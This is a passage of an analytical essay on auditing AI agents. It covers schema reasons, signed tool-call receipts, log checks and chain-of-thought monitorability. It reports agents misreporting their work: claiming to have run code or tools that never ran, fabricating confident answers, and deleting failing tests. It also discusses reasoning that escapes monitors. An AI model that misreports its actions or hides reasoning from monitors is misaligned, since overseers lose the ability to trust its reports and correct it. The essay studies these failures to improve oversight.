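Yuan and colleagues tested SAVeR with three small models on six benchmarks. HotpotQA, 2WikiMHQA and MuSiQue require combining facts from several sources. Natural Questions and FEVER depend on finding adequate evidence for an answer or claim, and Quoref tests whether a model can identify what expressions in a passage refer to. On HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the auditor found no violations in 81.4 percent of SAVeR's reasoning, compared with 24.9 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. SAVeR's answers were exactly correct 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for the chain of thought and 43.1 percent for a method in which several agents debate.

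The large improvement in SAVeR's reasoning partly results from how it was measured. SAVeR repairs its reasoning until the auditor finds no more problems, and the same auditing procedure then produces the score. An independent judge, preferably human, would give a better idea of how much the reasoning improved.

The repairs also did not make the answers more accurate, even though they made the reasoning much better supported. Without the repair step, SAVeR answered 44.0 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly more than with it, although only 33.7 percent of its reasoning was free of violations. The results on 2WikiMHQA show the same pattern. Perhaps the repairs rarely changed an answer, or they corrected about as many as they made wrong.

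Yuan and colleagues also use "faithful" in a different sense, calling a reasoning step unfaithful if the evidence doesn't support it well enough. In the causal sense, the guess of 3,700 seats could be faithful, since the model may have arrived at the number that way. And if the model already had the right answer for a bad reason, the repair would give it a better argument that played no part in finding the answer. SAVeR is useful for keeping unsupported claims out of an agent's memory, but that is a different goal from recording why the agent acted. The benchmarks involve answering questions and checking claims, so they don't show how the audit would work for an agent that edits files or issues invoices.

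### Why a fitting reason may not be the cause

A schema might secure three properties that are easy to run together:

- **Well-formedness:** every required field is present and has a valid value.
- **Consistency with the action:** the stated type and reason fit the command.
- **Causal influence on the action:** a relevantly different reason would have led to a different command.

Blocking invalid tokens guarantees that a record is well-formed. The Epistemic Agent's proposed checks cover a small part of consistency, and a capable model acting as a judge could cover more. But a well-formed, consistent reason may still have had no influence on the action.

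A reason can fit a command without having produced it. Suppose an agent reads the history *x*, chooses a command *a* and only then writes a reason *r* to suit it. For example, it might run `pytest -q` after every edit out of habit and enter "confirm that the fix works" each time. Every journal entry would be well formed, and every reason would fit its command.

Putting the reason first doesn't rule this out. Wei and colleagues argue that it does, on the basis of an equation that in the notation above reads

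P(*r*, *a* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *r*).

They take this to ensure that the reasoning comes before the tool's arguments and informs them. But the equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two variables, related or not. For the agent that has already settled on its command, P(*a* | *x*, *r*) equals P(*a* | *x*), so the reason makes no difference. The model writes the command after the reason, but it may have settled on the command before writing either. The `think` text can't affect what the tool does either, because the software removes it before running the call.

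If ordinary code acts on a field, that field is guaranteed to influence what the agent does. Parlant executes a tool call only if `should_run` is true, and the Epistemic Agent's harness blocks any call with an invalid type. But these checks only determine whether a proposed call goes ahead. Neither system has code that derives the command from the free-text reason that is supposed to explain it.

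Some evidence suggests that models settle on actions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two small reasoning models. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would call a tool, with scores above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations toward or away from a tool call reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

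The models often justified the reversal. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With its activations altered, it reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. A schema would have accepted that reasoning as a valid entry.

These results don't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues altered the activations throughout the response, so the change may have affected the reasoning, which then affected the decision. A probe can also succeed because the question makes the decision easy to predict. *Why2Speak* (2026) controlled for this by comparing its probes with predictions from the text alone, and found a model that seems to decide as it reasons. Before the reasoning, the probe scored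 0.66 at predicting whether the model would intervene, barely above the 0.63 from the text alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. For a classifier that decided directly, the probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. If both models had to fill in a reason before each action, their records could look the same.

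## The case for checking claims against the tool-call log

The model writes both an agent's program and its typed reasons. In a third approach, the harness, rather than the model, logs each tool call and its result. Software can check the agent's claims against that log.

The best-known case of a model making false claims about its tool use involves an early version of OpenAI's o3. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), the research lab Transluce reported 71 transcripts in which the model claimed to have run code on a laptop it didn't have. A log of its tool calls would have shown that the claims were false, however convincing they sounded.

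Later tests found similar behavior, sometimes caused partly by the harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them now old. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 percent of runs reported a tool's result when no tool had run. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model executed no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. The transcript of such a run contains a call followed by a plausible result, and only the harness's own record shows that the call was never executed.

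### Receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that checks an agent's claims before the user sees them. Whenever the harness runs a tool, it also writes a receipt. If a user asks for messages from Alice and the email search finds three, the receipt looks roughly like this:

```
id:            7f3a
tool_name:     email_search
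input_hash:    (hash of the search terms)
output_hash:   (hash of everything the tool returned)
result_count:  3
facts:         sender = Alice, subject = Deadline update
timestamp_ms:  1708300000000
duration_ms:   150
signature:     HMAC(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash
                    | timestamp_ms, secret key)
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if the text changes. An HMAC is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key. The harness has the key and the model doesn't, so the model can't forge a receipt. Ordinary code, written separately for each tool, extracts the facts from the output.

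The harness stores the receipt in a ledger for the session and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's id. The model then answers the user and adds a tag to each factual claim. The tag cites a receipt and classifies the claim, for example as direct tool output, an inference, or a report that nothing was found. (Basu takes the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge.)

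Suppose the agent now tells the user, "Alice sent you 5 emails", and tags this as direct tool output from receipt 7f3a. The software finds 7f3a in the ledger, recomputes the signature and confirms it matches. It then compares the claimed 5 with the recorded 3 and flags the claim. If the agent had cited a receipt that wasn't in the ledger, the lookup would have failed. If the agent had written that Alice seemed worried and tagged this as an inference, the software could have confirmed only that there were emails from Alice on which to base it.

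Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were clean, and the rest contained a deliberately inserted error of one of six types:

| Inserted error | Main check | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | Is the cited receipt in the ledger? | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | Is the recorded count zero? | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as the sender | Does it match the recorded facts? | 89.1% |
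| A wrong number of results | Does it match the recorded count? | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | Do the model's tag and the recorded facts fit the claim? | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | Was there a fetch, and does the page exist? | 78.4% |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds per response and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean scenarios. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87 percent.

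It's a little surprising that the first rate is below 100 percent, since looking up a missing receipt should always work. The misses presumably occur earlier, when the software looks for the claim in the agent's prose. Basu attributes some errors in Chinese, for example, to the way the language groups large numbers. The inserted errors were also close to ideal for the checks. Basu created a wrong count by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real mistakes may be much less clear-cut.

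Omitted calls are harder to check. The software can use the ledger to list receipts that an answer doesn't mention, but the test set had no such cases, so there is no detection rate to report. Not every omission is misleading, either. An agent may leave out ten useless searches for brevity, or it may run a flaky test five times and report only the pass. Both leave unmentioned receipts, so someone has to judge which ones the user needed to know about.

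Basu describes the result count as protected, but the signed text in the paper's listing includes neither the count nor the facts. The model can't edit stored receipts, so the example above still works, but someone with access to the ledger could change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature. Adding the count and the facts to the signed text would fix this.

### Checks on answers that agents wrote themselves

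Software that compares answers with logs has had mixed results on mistakes that agents made themselves. Gurram tried a simple monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. On the tasks where it withheld GPT-4o-mini's answer for this reason, the same model without the monitor was wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent across all tasks. This was partly because the monitor treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures. These percentages come from a crude method of scoring answers, but a stricter method also gave no sign that the monitor as a whole picked out wrong answers.

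In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. Between 6 and 26 percent of each agent's runs ended in a confident wrong answer. They first had a language model veto answers it considered fabricated. It vetoed 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

They then moved most of the checking into code. If none of an answer's main values appears in any tool output, the software sends the answer back for revision. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the software recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved, so that a correct total doesn't count as an invented number. With this monitor, the share of fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, and the share of correct ones rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. A stronger model also gave the agent advice whenever an error appeared, so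 the code checks probably account for only part of the improvement.

Some of the remaining wrong answers would pass any check of this kind. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because a faulty read had returned only half the rows. The agent had added those rows correctly, so recomputing the total from the log gives $32,000 again. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, which seems a strong word when the tool gave no warning, but the user still gets a wrong answer. Truncated data led to confident wrong answers in 38.3 percent of runs. When the tool reported that access was denied, agents mostly admitted failure or gave no result.

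### Claims attached to the wrong evidence

An accurate citation can be paired with an accurate log from the wrong run. Suppose a support agent reads a shop's refund policy on Monday, when customers have 30 days, and again on Friday, after the shop has cut the period to 14. Someone later files the claim "customers have 30 days" with a quotation from Monday's policy and the log of Friday's run. On Friday, the agent neither read that version of the policy nor made that claim.

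Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that ties the pieces together. It has four parts:

- The claim, with an "emission anchor" that gives its exact position in the run: the number of the event, the field, and the first and last characters. A checker cuts out that stretch of text and confirms that it is the claim.
- The source passage, with its document, position, exact wording and hash.
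- A hash of every event in the run, in order, up to and including the answer. Hu and colleagues call this sequence the execution prefix.
- A manifest that identifies the run and the version of the source that the agent was allowed to read.

The harness then computes one hash over all of them. Leaving out a fixed label, it is

*D*joint = SHA-256(*D*exec ‖ *h*claim ‖ anchor ‖ *H*sources ‖ *H*manifest),

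where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ means "followed by", *D*exec is the hash of the events and the other terms stand for the remaining parts. In the refund example, the anchor would fail because Friday's answer doesn't contain the claim. Even if it did, Monday's source and Friday's manifest would not reproduce the joint hash that the harness stored for either run.

This hash has no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole record can also recompute the hash. It protects the record only if the hash, or a copy of it, is stored where that person can't reach it.

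Hu and colleagues break the guarantee down into seven properties that they can test separately:

- Claim-emission binding: the agent made this claim at this point in the run.
- Source binding: the cited passage is in the document, word for word.
- Ordered-execution binding: nobody has added, removed or rearranged events.
- Oracle separation: the agent had no access to the answer key used for scoring.
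- Persisted-object replay: a fresh program can repeat all the checks from the saved files.
- Execution-rerun consistency: running the agent again under the same conditions gives the same events.
- Version and access binding: the agent saw this version of the source and had permission to.

Oracle separation matters mainly for benchmarks. Rerun consistency would be hard to achieve outside an experiment, because websites change and model outputs often vary from run to run. The other five would be useful to almost any auditor.

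To test the design, the team made 1,280 substitutions in valid receipts, such as moving a claim, a source or a whole log from one run to another. The checker caught 1,275. The full receipt, which records where in the run a claim was made, caught 99.2 percent of the transplanted claims, while a simpler record, with a citation and a log that shared a run number, caught only 22.7 percent.

The team also removed the properties one at a time. Detection of the attack that the removed property was meant to stop fell to between 1.6 and 6.3 percent, while detection of the other attacks stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect, but it confirms that the properties don't duplicate one another. Writing and checking a receipt took about 2 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent took 17 seconds.

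A claim can have a valid receipt even if the source doesn't support it. Two annotators judged 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third resolved their disagreements. If a valid receipt had counted as support, the system would have accepted 93.8 percent of the unsupported claims. Hu and colleagues therefore report support separately. One of their methods requires the numbers, names and dates in a claim to appear in the passage and checks for contradictory pairs such as "before" and "after". It accepted only 7.3 percent of the unsupported claims, but also rejected about 15 percent of the supported ones.

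### Trusting whoever keeps the log

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, classifies records by their origin, which is a useful way to compare these designs. The harness produces "instrumented" records as the agent runs, people or models add "inferred" ones afterwards, and the agent supplies "declared" ones. The stated reasons in the Epistemic Agent's journal and the tags in Basu's system are declared. The receipts are instrumented, so they can be used to check the tags.

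The survey separately classifies how well a record is protected against later changes. Most agent logs are just files. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Basu's and Hu's receipts offer more protection, but both designs assume that whoever runs the harness is honest.

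That assumption is reasonable when a company checks its own agent, but less so in a dispute between the company and a customer. With an HMAC, anyone who can check a signature can also forge one, because both require the same key. *CATP* (2026), a scheme for authorizing agents' actions, uses public-key signatures, which an outsider can check but not produce. The operator could still sign a false record, and *CATP* states that a receipt "cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty".

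*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request, rather than the caller, sign the receipt. A mail provider would then confirm that a message was sent, and the agent's operator could not invent one. This seems the best defense against a dishonest operator, but it works only with services that agree to issue receipts, and it can't cover commands that the agent runs on the operator's own machine.

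Even a log that accurately records each call the model wrote can be wrong about what ran. The harness usually records the call as written, but several programs may process the text before it reaches its target. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, give the example of `console.log("test")`, which can arrive as `console.log(test)`. They examined 47,828 shell calls from developers' ordinary work on Windows. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error about four times in five.

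So the one structural guarantee every agent seemed to have, that the harness runs each call as written, depends on the software between the harness and the program. Yang and colleagues built a repair that sends the command by a route the interfering program doesn't parse, such as a file, and refuses the call if no such route exists. On their benchmark, it recovered 79.2 percent of the failures that involved an altered call. A log would also be more reliable if it recorded what the receiving program got.

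### Events and reasons

With those precautions, a log shows which tools an agent called, with what arguments, and what came back, but not why the agent made a call or whether one result influenced the next step. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier, finds a news report about unpaid debts, and cancels an order. The report may have caused the cancellation, but the log would be the same if the agent had decided to cancel as soon as it read the user's request and had run the search out of habit.

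Wang and colleagues draw this distinction by separating use from dependence. A step uses a result if the result was among its inputs, which the harness can record. It depends on the result if a different result would have changed the step. Establishing dependence takes a rerun with the result changed or removed, or tracking of how information flows, and more detailed logging can't replace either. CaMeL's interpreter tracks information flow for its own programs. In an ordinary agent, though, every earlier result is an input to every later call, so an auditor learns almost nothing from knowing that the agent "used" one.

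In one such experiment, by Gurram, the harness intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In pairs where the altered call ran and no call failed validation, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. Tool results clearly influence answers on average, but finding this out required a second run of each task, and we can't tell from the average what happened in any particular run.

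Dependence is also different from justification. SAVeR's repairs could give an answer a better argument that played no part in producing it. Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Receipts don't establish justification either, and Basu lists reasoning errors among the things they don't protect against.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer who expects an auditor to ask why an agent acted should spend the budget on making runs replayable and on people to judge whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. Logging every token would be expensive and wouldn't show why the agent acted or whether the evidence supports its claims.

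Supporters of log checking can reply that people often don't need to know why an agent made a mistake. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent an email saying a handbook was attached, although its tool call contained no attachment. The recipient needs the handbook, whatever caused the mistake. Another agent claimed to see a page of reservation details without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the page. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed". Checking its claim against the log would have been enough to stop it before it created the events.

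The same is true of many ordinary questions about agents, such as whether a refund went out, which files an agent deleted, or whether customer data left the company. I think this reply is correct but incomplete.

A log can also rule out some reasons, though it can't confirm any. If an agent says it rolled back a change because the tests failed, but the log shows that it never ran them, the explanation is false. This works only when the stated reason mentions something that should have left a trace. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, it may have concluded that the test was obsolete, or it may have wanted the remaining tests to pass. Every entry in the log fits both reasons, even though the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with the next task.

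## The case for leaving the reasoning free-form

An agent's chain of thought can contain the reason that a log leaves out, such as why the coding agent deleted the failing test.

Supporters of free-form reasoning therefore want agents to write whatever helps them do the task. They would rather measure and preserve how much that text reveals than design forms for it. The best-known case for this view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 41 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper is mainly about catching misbehavior, but much of its argument applies to anyone who wants to know why an agent acted as it did.

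### What a form would miss

A form collects answers only to the questions its designer thought of, and in open-ended work the important fact is often one nobody expected. Korbak and colleagues point out that researchers have learned from agents' reasoning that a test was faulty, for example because of a bug in the harness, or that a model suspected it was being tested. The Epistemic Agent's seven types of act have no place for either kind of fact, though its free-text reason might.

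They also give the example of an agent that writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log alone wouldn't show that the website was the reason.

Their other argument against forms is about training. Developers typically reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, which pushes its reasoning to be useful but not to look good. The reasoning may therefore include things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A required reason field is part of the output, so the model presumably tries to make it look good, as it does with the rest of its output. The argument holds only as long as developers don't also reward reasoning for how it looks.

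### Writing as working memory

The central argument for free-form reasoning is about how these models compute. Nearly all of them are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers once for each token they produce. When the model computes a later token, it can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them. To get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model must write it as a token, which it then reads as input.

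Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. (Real layers can do more, but still a limited amount.) If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model needs at least ten passes, and it has to write something down between them. That text is part of the calculation, like the digits a person carries when doing long multiplication on paper.

This is the closest free-form reasoning comes to a structural guarantee, because it follows from the architecture and not from the model's honesty. But it is much weaker than the guarantee for the parking-lot program, because the model still has access to the whole input as well as the record M. The argument shows only that M must carry some information when the task is hard enough.

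The argument doesn't show what M carries. An agent that has to write thousands of words to find a bug may still decide, without writing anything, that deleting the test is easier. Korbak and colleagues accept that the visible reasoning on a hard task could look harmless while the reasoning that matters stays inside the model. The argument also doesn't ensure that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. In practice, models learn language from human writing and mostly use words as people do.

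In agents, tool calls and their results also go back into the model as input, so an agent that keeps notes in a file can use the file as part of its memory. The log would record those notes, but a monitor that read only the chain of thought would miss them.

Models also write reasoning they don't need. A model that could multiply 17 by 6 without writing out the steps may still write them because it learned to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. One way to tell the two apart is to have the model answer immediately and see whether it still succeeds.

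The difference matters because a habit is easier to lose than a necessity. If a developer penalizes long reasoning to save money, the model may drop steps that it doesn't need but a reader would want to see. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success so far in reading chains of thought comes from necessity and how much from habit.

### Measuring what a reader can learn

If free-form reasoning comes with so limited a guarantee, someone has to measure how informative it is. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* proposed a way to do this, which the company summarizes in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A monitor, usually another language model, reads some record of an agent's behavior and tries to predict a property of it, such as whether the agent cheated. The better the monitor can do this, the more "monitorable" the agent. OpenAI built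 13 evaluations, of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The experimenters change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the record that the change affected the agent's behavior.
- **Process:** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
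- **Outcome property:** The experimenters can establish some fact about the result independently, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict that fact.

The score, called g-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) multiplied by its specificity (the share of other cases it does not flag). Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 100 runs, and the monitor flags 40 of the cheating runs and 5 of the honest ones. Its sensitivity is 40/50 = 0.8, its specificity is 45/50 = 0.9, and g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

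Plain accuracy would be misleading when cheating is rare. If the agent cheated in 5 runs of 100, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95 percent of the time, but its g-mean² would be 0. A monitor that flags runs at random has a g-mean² of at most 0.25 on average.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that intervention evaluations need more care because they are meant to measure a counterfactual. If a model gives a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with it, at least 50 of those 70 answers should be due to the hint, but nobody can observe which ones, since each run happened only once. The paper's definition also leaves out cases where the hint changed the reasoning but not the answer.

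A monitor may predict correctly from text that played no part in the decision, so a high score doesn't prove causal faithfulness either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) therefore separately measures how much the answer depends on the written draft.

### Reasoning compared with actions

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one set of tasks, designed to show whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user.

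So a record of only logs probably loses a lot of information about why an agent acted. Reading the logs more carefully may not make up for this. When OpenAI let monitors of its o4-mini model think for longer, those with access to the model's reasoning improved faster than those without it.

The comparison does favor reasoning in some ways. Many of the questions are about influences and intentions, which a log could not show, and only some of the 24 test environments involve tools.

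In another OpenAI experiment, the experimenters asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and the model reasoned again before replying. Monitors got more information when they could read the new reasoning than when they saw only the new reply, and OpenAI concludes that models disclose less in their replies to users than in their reasoning. A reason stated in a tool call seems more like the reply than the reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and didn't test reason fields, but they suggest that a schema could replace the reasoning with something less informative. A developer can avoid this by keeping the free-form reasoning alongside the structured record.

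Other groups can now run similar tests because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for the score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding method, in which a capable model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These ratings are a quick way to notice a decline between two versions of a model, but they don't measure whether the model used the argument it wrote.

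### Training for better-supported reasoning

Developers could also try to train models to reason more faithfully. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries this for questions whose answers require facts from several documents. Standard reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the model guessed it or padded its reasoning with true but irrelevant facts. FaithRL changes the training in two ways.

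The first change concerns the answer. The reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it was right on a share *x*₀ of questions and wrong on a share *y*₀, then

- a correct answer, or a correct "I don't know", earns +*y*₀
- an unnecessary "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs *x*₀.

For a model that starts out right 60 percent of the time and wrong 16 percent, a correct answer adds 0.16 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.60. The model should guess only if it has at least a 79 percent chance of being right, because at 79 percent the expected gain (0.79 × 0.16) about equals the expected loss (0.21 × 0.60).

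The second change is to reinforce or penalize individual steps. The model writes several responses to each question, and a verifier checks whether each step uses only the evidence that the question requires. In responses that score above the group's average, training reinforces only the steps that pass this check. In the rest, it penalizes only the steps that fail, so the model doesn't unlearn sound steps that came before a wrong answer.

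On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent during training, while two methods that rewarded only outcomes produced no meaningful improvement. Gui and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. These are the averages over three benchmarks, where the remaining responses are unnecessary refusals:

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
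| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With the step checks only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| FaithRL (both) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came with the new answer reward, which does not depend on the reasoning. Adding the step checks lowered wrong answers by another 1.5 points and recovered most of the correct answers that had been lost. That is a useful gain for less than 15 percent more computation, but it is modest compared with the large change in the reasoning itself.

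As with SAVeR, "faithful" here means supported by the evidence. The training data must also list the evidence each question needs. Such datasets exist for questions about a fixed set of documents, but the list would be hard to write for a coding agent, which finds out what evidence matters as it works.

FaithRL also rewards the text of the reasoning directly, which Korbak and colleagues warn about. A model trained this way may learn to reason from the evidence, or only to write steps that satisfy the verifier. The higher share of supported steps is consistent with both. On grade-school math, which wasn't in the training data, the model's reasoning agreed with the reference solutions more often than after standard training, and its answers were more accurate. That is some evidence that it learned more than how to satisfy the verifier, but experiments that edit the reasoning would be a better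 test.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Strengthening a model's reasoning in the usual way can make its claims about tools less reliable. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models requests that required a particular tool and withholding that tool. For example, a model asked for the current time in Park Forest Village, with no clock available, should say that it can't give it. If the model instead invented a tool, and perhaps the tool's output, they counted a "tool hallucination". In a second version, the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and using it also counted.

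With no tools available, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hallucinated in 34.8 percent of cases before training. Reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks raised the rate to 90.2 percent when the model had to reason before each call, but only to 41.4 percent when it called tools directly. Training on math problems, which involved no tools, also increased hallucination.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, is associated with the increase. The two training methods were otherwise the same, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28. Some of the difference may therefore come from its having learned more thoroughly that calling a tool is rewarded. The models are also small and old, and the effect was weaker in a newer series, where switching on the reasoning mode of a 32-billion-parameter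 Qwen3 model raised hallucination with no tools from 5.1 to 8.8 percent.

Still, this is a problem for anyone who expects models that reason better to report more honestly. Yin and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and that training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced hallucination but made the model substantially less useful.

None of this shows that the reasoning was unfaithful. A model may reason that it should check the time, "call" a clock that doesn't exist and report the result. Its reasoning would then explain quite well what it did. The false claim could still be caught by checking the harness's log, which is a good reason to keep a log even when an agent's reasoning is easy to read.

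### When models need to write less

The main weakness of the case for free-form reasoning is that the necessity argument applies only to tasks a model can't do without writing, and models can do more tasks without writing as they improve. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

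Those times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how many dependent steps a model needs, so they don't contradict the argument about layers. A long enough calculation still has to pass through text. But the decisions an auditor asks about are often much simpler than a 40-minute math problem. Deciding to delete a test or cancel an order probably requires few dependent steps, even within a task that requires many. For such decisions, a reader depends mostly on the model's habit of writing down its reasons.

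The habit may also be weakening. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but warned that this might change.

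Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the decline to continue. They found that models become better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Better prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable, so developers can't simply avoid it. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI suggested running a smaller model that reasons for longer, which requires more computation and slightly lowers performance. Both would preserve some written reasoning, but a company would have to accept a weaker or more expensive product than its competitors'.

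Providers often show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, as Codex does, and the summary can leave out something important. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that access to reasoning helped monitors much less with a Claude model than with GPT-5, possibly because the testers had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning also limits research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses OpenAI's released evaluations, compares its model with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought.

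Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about publishing the full reasoning, because publication might pressure developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less informative for everyone. For now, a company that audits an agent built on someone else's model may have a complete log of the agent's tool calls but only a summary of its reasoning.

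## How much of an open-ended task can be written as checkable steps

An auditor who gets only a summary of an agent's reasoning would gain a lot from a formal record, if the agent can put enough of its work into one. The parking-lot program could offer a useful guarantee because it met four conditions:

- The task has a statement in a formal language.
- The action is a fixed function of the record, so the same record always leads to the same action.
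- The executor carries out the record and does nothing else.
- Each step has a check that people accept as showing whether the step was right.

A record is faithful if it determines the action and the executor adds nothing. The formal statement connects the record to what the user wanted, and the checks let a reader judge whether each step was good. Without them, a record can be faithful but useless, like the one-line program `answer = 5`.

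### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a calendar app that shows some meetings at the wrong hour. The cause turns out to be a date parser that drops the time zone. In the table, the record is whatever the agent has written by each point, such as a reason, a test or a patch.

| Step | Formal statement? | Record fixes the action? | Executor adds nothing? | Accepted check? |
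|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | Once there is a test | Yes, given the test | Yes, in a sandbox | Partly |
| Suspect a cause | Rarely | No | Nothing to execute | Only a later experiment |
| Choose a file | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Edit the code | Once there is a patch | Given the patch, but not given the reason | Yes | Partly |
| Run the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes |
| Decide to stop | Only with a fixed rule | Only with a fixed rule | Yes | Rarely |

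Running the tests is the only step that clearly meets all four conditions. Reproducing the bug comes close, but it requires writing a test, which is the translation step again. The test could run and fail because of daylight saving time, which has nothing to do with the complaint.

The harness applies the patch character by character, but the agent's stated reason for the patch can fit several different ones. If the reason is "the parser drops the time zone", the agent could fix the parser, correct the hour in the display code, or store every time in UTC. Choosing which file to edit has the same problem, except when an error message includes the location of the faulty line, in which case ordinary code could choose the file.

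An agent can decide when to stop by following a rule such as "stop when all tests pass". But if no test covers recurring meetings, the agent has to judge whether to look at them too.

So the conditions mostly hold for the tests, paths and patches an agent produces from its judgments, but mostly fail for the judgments themselves, which are what an auditor would ask about.

### Coverage and content

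A designer can bring every one of these steps under a program:

```
while True:
    action = ask_model("What should I do next?", history)
    if action == "stop":
        break
    history += run(action)
```

This plan covers the whole task, and the agent can't depart from it. But the plan is just the ordinary agent loop written out, so it doesn't explain any particular action. In Garby and colleagues' test, one planner wrote a general-purpose interpreter, which was a more elaborate version of the same kind of plan.

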